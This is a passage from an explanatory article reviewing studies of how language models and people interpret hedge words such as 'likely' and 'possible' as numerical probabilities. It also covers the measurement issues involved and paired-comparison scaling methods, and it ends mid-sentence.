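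Dai and Wang studied confidence ratings, but rounding would also affect the numbers models give for hedge words, as it does when people answer. A change from 70 to 75 may reflect a tiny change in whatever produces the number, and repeated sampling won't recover a finer value if the model always rounds 72 to 70. Asking the question on two scales would help show how much of an answer is due to rounding. On a scale from 0 to 20, for example, 70% becomes 14 and 75% becomes 15, so a preference for multiples of five would favour 75%. Dai and Wang found that ratings on the 0–20 scale separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better, but GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five about 61% of the time.

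A model may also read the scale backwards. In preliminary tests, Petridis and colleagues found that models sometimes treated higher numbers as meaning less likely, so they added a line to the prompt stating that a higher number always means more likely. An average can hide this mistake. If a model gives "very unlikely" a 5 in eight conversations and a 95 in the other two, the mean is a reasonable-looking 23, but the standard deviation of 36 reveals the problem.

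*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a check for models that score texts, in which the meanings of the scale's points are swapped but the numbers stay the same. For a hedge word, 0 would mean the event is sure to happen and 100 that it is sure not to, so a model that answered 70 for "likely" should now answer 30. When Dai and Wang swapped the endpoint labels for GPT-5.2, its confidence ratings became only slightly less informative about whether its answers were correct, though the swap may affect smaller models more.

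Temperature changes the measured spread as well as the average. In the example with a mean of 73.5, the standard deviation is 3.4 at a temperature of 0.5, 3.9 at 1 and 4.0 at 2. Spreads are therefore comparable only if the models ran at the same temperature, and providers' defaults may differ.

When a model reasons before answering, its probabilities for the final number are usually less spread out. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o score texts from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. On one set of texts, the standard deviation of its next-token distribution was 10.3% of the scale without an explanation and 3.9% after one. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 10.1% to 6.0%. They suggest that the score is nearly determined once the model has followed one line of reasoning. They used only the most probable explanation each time, so sampling several explanations may restore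 some of the lost variation.

Even the wording around the answer affects the measurement. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compared the confidence that models state with the confidence implied by their token probabilities, mainly in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the answer fixed but changed the context in which they read the token probabilities, the gap between the two measures shifted by about as much as the gap itself. Researchers who report a distribution for "likely" should therefore also report the exact prompt.

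### Eleven words and nineteen models

The broadest direct-scaling study of hedge words in language models so far is by Petridis and colleagues (August 2026). It covered 19 models from six companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and small open models such as Mistral-7B. Eleven of the models came from OpenAI, so the averages lean towards that company's models. The study tested eleven words. Eight formed pairs of opposites, such as "unlikely" and "likely" (the table below lists all four pairs), and the other three were "possible", "even chance" and "almost certain". Each model answered ten times per word, giving 2,090 answers for each version of the prompt. The human benchmark was the averages Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies.

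The models' average values put the words in the same order as people's. For "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", the models' values were close to the human ones and varied little between models. The agreement on these three words is less impressive because the prompt had already defined 0, 50 and 100 in nearly the same terms.

The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. The human average is a poor target because people's answers cluster near zero and near 50. The models' average is close to the upper cluster, and the prompt's mention of a coin flip at 50 may have moved their answers toward that number. Against the average of 42 given by Ulmer and colleagues, the gap would be 9 points instead of 14.

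Petridis and colleagues then checked whether opposites add up to 100, as they would if "likely" were 80 and "unlikely" 20. They calculated the gap

$$D=\text{mean for the word}+\text{mean for its opposite}-100$$

for four pairs. The last column below is half the difference between the models' gap and people's gap, which gives the average amount by which the models' numbers for the two words exceed the human ones.

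| Pair | Gap, models | Standard deviation across models | Gap, people | Average excess per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.07 | 1.24 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | 2.89 | −7 | 1.4 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.75 | 6.91 | −16 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.29 | 5.37 | −15 | 5.4 |

The models' numbers for pairs of opposites add up to closer to 100 than people's do, but this doesn't show that models use opposites more logically. People's sums fall short of 100, so any upward shift in both words brings the total closer to it. Petridis and colleagues found such a shift for both positive and negative words, whether or not the models gave an explanation (*p* < .01 in each case). When the models gave only a number, the shift appeared to be about 2 points larger for negative words, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The difference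 was not significant when the models also gave an explanation.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the choice of human data. The models' averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 95.7, compared with 85 for Mosteller and Youtz and 91.6 for the means in Kucharski's quiz. Wintle and colleagues obtained mean best estimates of 22 and 75 when people saw the phrases without a sentence. Those add up to 97, so the upward shift for this pair disappears against their data. The evidence of an upward shift is stronger for "improbable" and "probable", which add up to 91.3 for the models and 84 for Mosteller and Youtz. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists medians of 10 and 70 from the University of Illinois survey, which add up to 80. Medians and means are not strictly comparable, because a few very high answers for "improbable" would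 raise the mean but barely affect the median.

Petridis and colleagues warn that the shift could mislead readers. If a model attaches a higher probability to "unlikely" than a patient does, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will be too reassured. This assumes that models choose words by the same scale they use to interpret them. In a separate round-trip test, this was roughly true for most of the models but not all.

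In a second version of the prompt, Petridis and colleagues asked for a reason of three or four sentences along with the number. This made a typical model more consistent, most clearly for "very unlikely", but increased the differences between models. For "possible" and "probable", the numbers from some of the smaller models, such as Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, moved further from people's. A researcher who looked at only one model could therefore mistake its greater consistency for greater accuracy.

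The explanations showed that two models had misinterpreted the task. GPT-5.4 nano's answers for "impossible" became much more varied. Some explanations correctly led to a number near zero, others led to 50 because the prompt gave no further context, and at least one reversed the scale and led to 90. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, made errors on "certain" and "almost certain". Several of its replies estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing, and one of these gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%.

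Several larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, also varied more when asked to explain "possible". Petridis and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched between the same readings of the word that people disagree on. They collected ten answers per model and did not test whether the answers formed two groups.

Reasoning may not have caused these changes. Petridis and colleagues say the explanation comes before the final answer, but their prompt asks for a "number" field followed by a "reason" field. Unless it reasons privately first, a model that follows this order chooses its number before explaining it. GPT-5.4 nano's argument for 90 could then have justified a bad answer rather than caused it. Reversing the two fields would be an easy way to test this.

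### Seventeen phrases in sentences

Tang and colleagues reported less agreement between models and people. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and ERNIE 4.0, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. They took their 17 phrases, which did not include "possible", from the University of Illinois survey and used the answers of its 123 participants as the human benchmark.

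The phrases were put into 15 short sentences, such as "The museum {} gets crowded on weekends", 11 longer ones, and 10 with "he" or "she" as the subject. Each model answered once per sentence at temperature 0. The spread for a phrase therefore shows how much the number changes from sentence to sentence, not how much it would vary if the model answered the same question again.

On the short English sentences, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people for 11 of the 17 phrases and GPT-4 for 12. *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article by Ballon from the researchers' institute, gives a count of 13 for the version published in *npj Complexity* in 2026. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely", by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance", and not at all for "almost certain", "highly likely" or "about even". GPT-3.5 was generally closer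 to people than the more capable GPT-4, differing by only 5 points for "probable". The Llama models were often further away.

*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), written by one of the researchers, illustrates the findings with a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% and a reader who takes it to mean 65%. The 15-point gap matches GPT-4's result, but the median answer in the survey was 70%, not 65%. The example also has the model choose the word, whereas the experiment asked models to interpret it.

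The sentences with "he" or "she" produced less varied answers. For "improbable", "highly unlikely" and "highly likely", some models gave only one number. Kejriwal writes that answers often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she", but the preprint found almost no difference between the two. Ballon reports that any gendered pronoun made the answers less varied, and that the researchers attribute this to formulaic sentences in the training data.

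The design can't show that the pronoun was responsible. All ten gendered sentences describe habits, such as waking at 6 a.m. or taking the bus to work. The 15 neutral ones are more varied, with subjects including a film festival, a military airfield and a holiday in Spain. A more uniform set of sentences could produce more uniform answers even with "they" as the subject. Testing the pronoun's effect would require sentences that differ only in that word.

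Tang and colleagues also translated the short sentences into Chinese. The median for "highly likely" changed by 10 points for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For "we doubt", it changed by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 for GPT-4. Some of this may be due to translation, since the common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean to suspect that something is true. ERNIE's answers in Chinese differed significantly from the survey for 12 of the 17 phrases, including by 40 points for "we doubt". But the survey's participants answered in English, so a survey of Chinese speakers would be a better benchmark for separating differences between people and models from differences between languages.

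Another experiment tested the reverse, turning numbers into words. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 20 measurements, such as heights, and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall in a given range. The 360 questions varied the range, the spread of the measurements and the list of phrases. The researchers checked whether GPT-4 chose opposite phrases for opposite events, phrases for higher probabilities as the range widened, and the phrase that matched the share of measurements in the range.

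GPT-4 did better than random guessing on every check. Its score for moving in the right direction was almost perfect, but mostly because it kept choosing the same phrase, which the scoring rule accepted. Asking it to calculate the probability first significantly improved only the match between the phrase and the measurements. The rule for that match was strict in places. In one example, 12 of the 20 heights (60%) were below 99. "Maybe" counted as correct and "likely" as wrong, because the range for "likely" started just above 61%.

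### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Petridis and colleagues write of "surprising fidelity" to human norms, while Kejriwal's article speaks of a huge problem. The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Petridis and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge words | 11, including "possible" | 17, without "possible" |
| Question | word on its own | word in a sentence |
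| Models | 19, up to GPT-5.5 | 5, up to GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0 |
| Answers | 10 per word, default temperature | 1 per sentence, temperature 0 |
| Human benchmark | averages from 20 studies | answers of 123 people |
| Main comparison | averages and word order | tests for differences between distributions |

Much of the disagreement comes from the last row. A model can put every word in the right order and still be 10 points off on most of them. Tang and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether those from one group tend to be higher. It can detect quite small differences. GPT-3.5's 5-point difference for "probable" was significant at the 1% level, yet it is about as large as the average excess that Petridis and colleagues' data imply for "likely" and "unlikely". Petridis and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between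 models' numbers and people's, so the two studies partly agree on the facts but describe them differently.

Tang and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. They sorted the answers into 20 bins, each five points wide, and calculated

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where *P*(*i*) and *Q*(*i*) are the shares of the two groups' answers in bin *i*. Suppose a model always answers 70 for "likely", and 30% of people answer in the same bin. With *P* for the model and natural logarithms, the divergence is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2, even if 70 is exactly the median human answer. The model loses points for lacking the spread of a crowd, although its answers come from a single system. The Mann–Whitney test would probably find nothing wrong with it. The two measures disagreed in the real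 data too. ERNIE's divergence from people was low for 16 of the 17 phrases, but the Mann–Whitney test found significant differences for 12.

The word lists matter less than their lengths suggest. The two lists share only "almost certain", "probable", "likely", "unlikely" and "improbable", and each has some easy items. Petridis and colleagues included three words that their own scale nearly defined, and Tang and colleagues included "about even", on which people already agree.

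These choices don't fully explain GPT-4's 15-point difference for "likely", and the human benchmark doesn't explain it either, because 70% is a typical result for this word. The cause could be the older model, since Petridis and colleagues tested the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not GPT-4. It could also be the sentences, since a model that assigns a high probability to museums being crowded on weekends may give a high number whatever the hedge word. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask the same model about the word both on its own and in sentences.

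## Whether the number depends on the sentence

A table that lists "likely" as 70% is useful only if a reader can apply the number to the next sentence that contains the word. This requires three things:

- the word has a stable meaning
- the rest of the sentence adds nothing to that meaning
- the number a person or model gives reflects the word, and not their own view of the event

Among people, word meanings are fairly stable as long as the setting stays the same. The other two conditions often don't hold, and a 2024 experiment found that they don't hold for language models either.

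### How stable the meanings are

Wallsten and Budescu describe experiments in which membership functions measured in one task predicted the same people's choices and bids in other tasks. In a 1991 experiment by Fillenbaum and colleagues, the membership functions for words such as "likely" stayed the same whether or not phrases such as "very likely" were also available. The extra phrases only made people less inclined to call "likely" the most appropriate word for some events.

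Changing the subject matter has a larger effect, even on people who use a word by a fixed rule at work. The US National Weather Service allowed its forecasters to write "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30%, 40% or 50%. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) asked professional forecasters to interpret the word in medical situations. According to Wallsten and Budescu, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% on average when it referred to an ankle twisted in a soccer game being sprained rather than broken, and 18% when it referred to life-threatening effects of a flu shot.

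### Common events and severe ones

Sprained ankles are common and life-threatening reactions to flu shots are rare. An event's base rate is how common it is, before anyone says anything about the particular case. The two medical events also differ in other ways, so Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox ran a second experiment with students. They wrote pairs of forecasts with similar content but different base rates, using base rates judged by a separate group of students. For example, snow in the North Carolina mountains has a higher base rate in December than in October, and people give "probable" a higher number for December.

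The base rate strongly affected neutral words, such as "possible", and words for high probabilities. It had much less effect on words for low ones. The answers looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate, which a simple formula can express:

$$\text{answer}=(1-\lambda)\,m+\lambda\,b$$

Here *m* is the probability the word conveys on its own, *b* is the base rate and *λ* is the weight the listener gives the base rate. If "likely" means 70% on its own and *λ* is .3, the answer is 73% for an event with a base rate of 80% and 55% for one with a base rate of 20%. For words such as "rarely", *λ* would have to be smaller.

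Severity also matters. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that people gave higher numbers for the same phrase when the event was more serious. In one of their tasks, described in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people judged what probability their doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so in medicine severity tends to raise the number while the base rate lowers it, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor the base rate explained. Not every study finds this effect of severity. Wallsten and Budescu cite one in which cancer patients responded similarly to verbal descriptions of the risk of death and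 of illness from a blood transfusion.

Ulmer and colleagues report that people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) explain this severity effect by politeness. They argue that the more severe the condition, the more likely a listener is to hear "possible" as tact instead of doubt. A doctor who is fairly sure of a bad diagnosis may say "possibly" to soften the news, so the listener assumes a higher probability. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* notes further studies in which listeners adjusted the numbers they gave when they assumed that a speaker was being polite or cautious.

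If this explanation is right, the listener is still answering a question about the doctor's beliefs. The sentence changes the number the listener gives, but the listener's own opinion of the diagnosis need not affect it.

### The listener's own view

Researchers can test whether the listener's opinion matters by replacing the vague word with a number. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber had people read descriptions of events with experts' numerical forecasts, then rate how certain the events seemed on scales without numbers. The ratings still changed with the context. A forecast of 70% leaves little room for interpretation, so the differences probably came from the participants' own sense of the event. Some of the effect depended on how typical the event seemed of the situation, independently of what people believed about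 base rates.

A person who is asked what "likely" means in a sentence may give a number that mixes the speaker's confidence in the claim with their own. This matters even more for language models, which learn a great deal of general knowledge in training and may apply it without being asked.

### An experiment with true and false statements

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can report a speaker's confidence without mixing in their own. The models read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and had to give the probability, from Maria's perspective, that her boss has two pets, as a multiple of five from 0 to 100.

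They combined 14 hedge words with two sets of 60 statements. One set contained statements that nobody can check without more information, such as claims about an acquaintance's pets or plans. The other set came from 30 easy trivia questions, each supplying a true statement and a false one, such as "the nearest planet to the sun is Mercury" and the same sentence with Mars. In the United States, 94 people judged statements from the uncheckable set, answering twice for each word, and 89 others judged statements from the checkable set. Ten models answered all 840 combinations of word and statement in each set, at a temperature of 0.

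Belem and colleagues asked four of the models directly whether the checkable statements were true. The models labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly, depending on the model and on whether the statements were true or false, so a statement's truth is a reasonable stand-in for what the model believes.

The main measure, proportional agreement, is the chance that an answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. If *P*(*k* | *w*) is the share of human answers for word *w* that equal *k*, and *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ are a model's answers for that word, then

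$$\text{agreement}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(k_i\mid w)$$

Belem and colleagues averaged this over the 14 words, always taking *P* from the human answers to the uncheckable statements. Suppose 30% of people's answers for "likely" were 70 and 10% were 80. A model then scores 30% each time it answers 70 and 10% each time it answers 80. A model that always gave the most common human answer would score 27.6% on average. The table also shows the mean error, the distance between the model's average for a word and people's average.

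| | Agreement (%), uncheckable | Agreement (%), checkable | Mean error, uncheckable | Mean error, checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 17.6 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemini | 25.4 | 21.3 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6 | 18.9 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.8 | 15.2 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 18.6 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.7 | 15.3 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
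| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 15.2 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.1 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 25.1 |

On the uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models agreed with the human answers significantly better than individual people did, and Belem and colleagues describe these seven as human-like. But a model can beat the average person on this measure by consistently giving the most common answer, without understanding the word any better. If people's answers for a word are split among three numbers in the proportions .5, .3 and .2, two people agree .5² + .3² + .2² = 38% of the time on average, while a model that always gives the most common answer agrees with a person 50% of the time. The small mean errors are better evidence that the seven models give the words roughly the same probabilities as people do.

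On the checkable statements, agreement fell for every model, by 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 for people. Only four models still did better than individual people. Belem and colleagues then took the six models with the highest agreement and compared their answers for true and false statements with the same hedge words. The answers were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. The difference for people, which the paper shows only in a chart, is much smaller.

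The size of the shift depended heavily on the word. The shift for "possible" was 49.5 points, which contributes 3.5 points to the average over 14 words, about half of that average. Shifts also tended to be larger for words such as "likely" than for their opposites. People showed a similar pattern in the base-rate experiments, with strong effects on neutral and high-probability words and weaker effects on low-probability ones.

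An average over true and false statements can hide such a shift because the two changes partly cancel out. This may be why GPT-4's mean error fell on the checkable statements even though its agreement with people got worse.

The overall figure of 7.0 points is only a rough guide. When Belem and colleagues took the models' token probabilities into account, as at a temperature of 1, the differences were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. They also tested 400 statements about school science, where the differences ranged from 5.9 points for OLMo to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B, excluding Gemma 2B, which showed no clear difference. They describe these differences as smaller than in the main experiment. But if Llama's was 17.3 and those of the other five leading models were at least 5.9, the average for the six was at least 7.8, which is higher than the overall figure of 7.0.

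The examples in the prompt probably don't explain the result. The prompt opened with two solved examples, and in the checkable set the one answered 0 was a false statement and the one answered 100 was true. This could have taught a model to answer according to whether a statement was true. But when Belem and colleagues tried other combinations of true and false examples with three OpenAI models, the answers changed little.

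These findings are for models from the first half of 2024, and no study appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. Petridis and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5, but they deliberately left out the speaker and the statement, so we can't tell from their results whether the shift has disappeared.

The closest later evidence comes from *On Fact and Frequency*, in which Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) added expressions of uncertainty to false climate claims that three fairly small models had correctly labelled false. The models stopped labelling the claims false in about 25% of cases overall, and in about half of cases for wordings such as "it is believed". Some of these changes are reasonable, because "some people believe the earth is flat" is a true statement about people. The result shows that a hedge can change how a model judges a claim. Belem and colleagues studied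 the reverse effect, in which a model's judgement of the claim changes how it interprets the hedge.

### When background knowledge is sensible

One could defend the models by saying that any sensible listener uses background knowledge, but whether that is right depends on the question being asked. Ulmer and colleagues note that the credibility of information depends on the reliability of the source and the plausibility of the content, but that understanding a statement is different from believing it.

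Suppose a forecaster writes "snow is likely" three times as often before days with snow as before days without it. Someone who reads that phrase should multiply the odds of snow by three. If it snows on half of all days, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If it snows on a tenth of all days, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. The same word should lead to very different numbers here because the question is whether it will snow.

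The hedge should hardly matter to a listener who already knows the fact. If Maria thinks it unlikely that Mercury is the nearest planet to the sun, the statement is still almost certainly true. Models that judged the statements instead of Maria's belief in them would have given answers close to 100 for the true ones and close to 0 for the false ones. The average difference of 7 points suggests that the models' answers mostly reflected Maria's belief, with some influence from their own knowledge.

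Background knowledge can affect the answer even when the question is about Maria's confidence, since people are more often confident of true statements than of false ones. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which studies how models treat sentences like "it is raining, but I don't believe it", uses a formula for a listener who takes this into account. Applied to hedge words, the formula uses Bayes' theorem in the same way as the calculation of a usage distribution, except that the prior is how common the listener expects each level of confidence to be.

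In an invented example, speakers are 10%, 50% or 90% confident in a trivia statement. When the statement is true, a tenth of speakers are 10% confident, a fifth are 50% confident and the rest are 90% confident. When it is false, the shares at 10% and 90% are swapped. If speakers use "possible" equally often at every level, the word gives no information about their confidence, and the best estimate of Maria's confidence is 74% for a true statement and 26% for a false one. This 48-point difference is close to what the models showed. If speakers use "possible" eight times as often at 50% as at the other two levels, the estimates are 60% and 40%.

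A large shift for "possible" could come from reading the word logically and assuming that Maria knows her trivia. The shift is much smaller among people, which suggests that they don't combine the two this way.

The formula also shows when background knowledge can't justify a reading. *Assertion and Belief* points out that if a speaker would never use a word in some situation, no prior can make that situation a sensible reading of the word. A model that never writes "unlikely" when it is 90% confident should not conclude that Maria is 90% confident when she uses the word, even if the claim is true.

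Confusing what a speaker believes with what is true can distort summaries. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two short passages in which scientists considered something "probable". When the passage was about human activity as the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" this. When it was about early vaccination and autism, ChatGPT wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". A reader who wants to know whether vaccines cause autism should give the established evidence far more weight than this passage. But a headline about what the scientists believe should treat "probable" the same way in both cases.

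### Crossing words with statements

To separate the two kinds of judgment, a researcher can combine every hedge word with every statement and ask two questions about each combination: how probable the speaker thinks the statement is, and how probable it actually is. For either question, the model's answers can then be split into parts:

$$y_{wsr}=\mu+\alpha_w+\beta_s+\gamma_{ws}+\varepsilon_{wsr}$$

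Here *y* is the answer for word *w* in statement *s* on attempt *r*, and *μ* is the overall average. The word effect *α* is how far the word moves the answer from that average, and the statement effect *β* is how far the statement moves it regardless of the word. The interaction *γ* accounts for statements that affect some words more than others, and *ε* is the variation between repeated answers.

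An invented example with two words and two statements shows the calculation:

| | True statement | False statement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Possible | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| Mean | 75 | 40 | 57.5 |

The word effects are +12.5 for "likely" and −12.5 for "possible", and the statement effects are +17.5 for the true statement and −17.5 for the other. Adding the effects for "possible" and the true statement to the overall average gives 62.5. The actual answer is 70, so the interaction is +7.5. A single number for each word would be accurate only if the statement effects and interactions were close to zero.

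These effects show that the statement matters, but not whether the model's own opinion of it is responsible. To test this, the researcher also asks the model how probable each statement is, without mentioning Maria or a hedge, and calculates how much the answers for each hedge word rise with that probability. If the models' own probabilities were close to 100 for true statements and 0 for false ones, the shifts that Belem and colleagues found would amount to about 0.07 points per point of the model's own probability on average, and 0.5 for "possible". The figure should be small when the question is about the speaker, and close to 1 when it is about the event and the model already knows the answer. The researcher should also include statements of middling plausibility, since trivia covers only the two extremes.

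Replacing the hedge with a number would make a useful control, much like Windschitl and Weber's forecasts. If Maria believes there is a 70% chance that a statement is true, the correct answer about her belief is 70, whatever the statement. A model whose answer still varies with the statement is mixing in its own estimate of how likely the statement is. If its answer varies only when Maria uses a hedge word, the model may be reasonably inferring what she meant.

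Belem and colleagues' data already contain every combination of word and statement for the question about the speaker, so a new study would mainly need to add the question about the event and the numerical control. It could also vary pronouns and languages, as Tang and colleagues did. An answer of 95 has little room to rise, so words near the ends of the scale can create an interaction even if the model treats all words alike. This wouldn't explain a difference between "likely" and "unlikely", which lie at similar distances from the two ends.

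The number of statements matters more than the number of repeats. Suppose the answers for one word have a standard deviation of 10 points from statement to statement and 5 points from one attempt to the next. With *S* statements and *R* attempts at each, the standard error of the word's average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{S}+\frac{5^2}{S R}}$$

Asking about one sentence 100 times leaves an error of 10 points, while asking about 20 sentences five times each reduces it to 2.3.

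## Inferring the numbers from paired comparisons

The number a model states for a hedge word also depends on the scale, the sentence and a tendency to round. Psychologists had a similar problem with human ratings, because someone who rates things from 0 to 10 has to decide what a 7 means. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) points out that people interpret such scales differently, and that one person's interpretation can change from day to day. It mentions a popular set of image-quality ratings collected in seven sessions, each covering one type of distortion. The researchers who collected them had to run eight further experiments to align the seven scales.

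In indirect scaling, the subject only compares things, and the researcher infers their sizes from the pattern of answers. Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics in the nineteenth century, and the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, writing in the 1920s, both based their measurements on how often people confuse two things. If people often misjudge which of two weights is heavier, the weights must feel nearly the same.

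Two comparison tasks suit hedge words. In one, the subject chooses which of two probabilities a word describes better, and we can estimate the word's membership function from these choices. In the other, the subject chooses which of two phrases expresses the higher probability, and we can use these choices to place the phrases on a common scale.

### One word and two probabilities

Wallsten and colleagues used the first task to measure membership functions in 1986. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) compared it with direct rating. Twenty graduate students each judged five phrases, out of 13 in total. To show a probability without using numbers, the computer drew a spinner, a disc with a red part and a yellow part, and the size of the yellow part showed the probability.

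For the direct ratings, a phrase appeared above one spinner, and the student moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow. For the comparisons, the phrase appeared above two spinners, and the student moved the arrow towards the spinner the phrase described better, and further if the difference was larger. Each phrase had six probabilities, which make 15 pairs.

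Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be the arrow's position, from 1 at the end next to probability *i* to 0 at the end next to probability *j*. An arrow in the middle gives .5. The researcher converts each position into a difference and averages the differences for each probability:

$$D(i,j)=2R(i,j)-1,\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}D(i,j)$$

*D* runs from −1 to 1, and swapping the two probabilities changes only its sign. Suppose someone compares three probabilities as descriptions of "likely" and gives *R*(.7, .5) = .9, *R*(.7, .9) = .6 and *R*(.9, .5) = .8. The differences are then .8, .2 and .6:

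| | Against .5 | Against .7 | Against .9 | Row mean | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 0 | −.8 | −.6 | −.467 | 0 |
| .7 | .8 | 0 | .2 | .333 | 1 |
| .9 | .6 | −.2 | 0 | .133 | .75 |

The last column is each mean minus the lowest mean, divided by the range, so the values run from 0 to 1. For this person, "likely" describes 70% best and 90% nearly as well.

The arithmetic produces a curve even from random answers, so the researcher has to check that the answers behave like distances along a line. The main condition applies to adjacent gaps. Suppose a word fits *a* better than *b* by at least as much as it fits *d* better than *e*, and fits *b* better than *c* by at least as much as it fits *e* better than *f*. Then it must fit *a* better than *c* by at least as much as it fits *d* better than *f*. In the example, "likely" fits 70% better than 90%, so its advantage at 70% over 50%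 must be at least as large as its advantage at 90% over 50%. An answer of .95 for *R*(.9, .5) would violate this condition. Direct ratings have no such check, because any set of ratings forms some curve. According to Rapoport and colleagues, the 1986 answers met the conditions to a very high degree.

Even perfectly consistent answers determine only the differences between values. The zero in the table means that 50% was the worst of the three probabilities, not that "likely" fails to cover it. Suppose the researcher adds a spinner at 20%, and the person finds it slightly worse than the one at 50%, by .2 on the new scale. The zero moves to 20%, and the values for 50%, 70% and 90% become .2, 1 and .8. The gap between 70% and 90% is still a third of the gap between 50% and 90%.

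Paired comparisons cause a problem for "possible" on its logical reading. If the word fits 30%, 60% and 90% equally well, every arrow stays in the middle and every difference is zero, just as if the word fit none of them. Rescaling would then stretch any slight variation in the answers into a full curve from 0 to 1. Researchers can detect this by checking the differences before rescaling. Including 0% among the probabilities also gives the curve a point where the word clearly doesn't apply.

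### Are comparisons better than ratings?

Both methods were reliable in the 1987 experiment. The correlation between a person's values in two sessions averaged .86 for each method, and the two curves for the same person and phrase nearly always had a similar shape. About 90% of the curves made sense for the phrase. For example, all 42 monotonic curves for low-probability phrases fell as the probability rose.

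The two methods differed in the height of their curves. The directly rated curve lay above the one inferred from paired comparisons in 52 of 100 cases and below it in 11, and in the remaining 37 neither was consistently higher. A higher curve means that a phrase covers more probabilities to a greater degree, so direct ratings made the phrases look vaguer, except for "possible", which showed no clear difference.

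To find out which method was more accurate, Rapoport and colleagues also had the students rank the six spinners by how well the phrase described them. The average rank correlation with this order was .82 for the direct ratings and .88 for the comparisons. The comparisons matched the order more closely for 15 of the 20 students.

The finding about order is more secure than the one about vagueness. A curve's height depends on its zero, and Rapoport and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test their assumption that the two methods share a scale. The rank correlations don't need that assumption. But a ranking is a series of comparisons, so it may share some of the quirks of paired comparisons. Rapoport and colleagues consider the comparisons probably more accurate, but they also find the results close enough that direct rating, which needs far fewer judgments, will often do.

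Adding "very" also changed the shape of the curves, which a single number for each phrase would not capture. Half of the comparison curves for "likely", "probable" and their opposites rose to a peak and then fell. With "very" added, 17 of 20 only rose or only fell across the range. So for many people, "likely" describes a 77% chance better than a 95% chance, while "very likely" describes a 95% chance best. "Rather" had no consistent effect, which suggests that people understand it in different ways.

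### Which phrase is more probable?

In the other task, the subject sees two words, such as "likely" and "possible", and chooses the one that stands for the higher probability, without judging fit. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes the two usual models of such choices.

Thurstone assumed that the impression a phrase makes varies from one occasion to the next. Each time, the subject in effect draws a value for each phrase from a normal distribution, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and chooses the phrase with the higher value. The probability of choosing phrase *i* over phrase *j* is then

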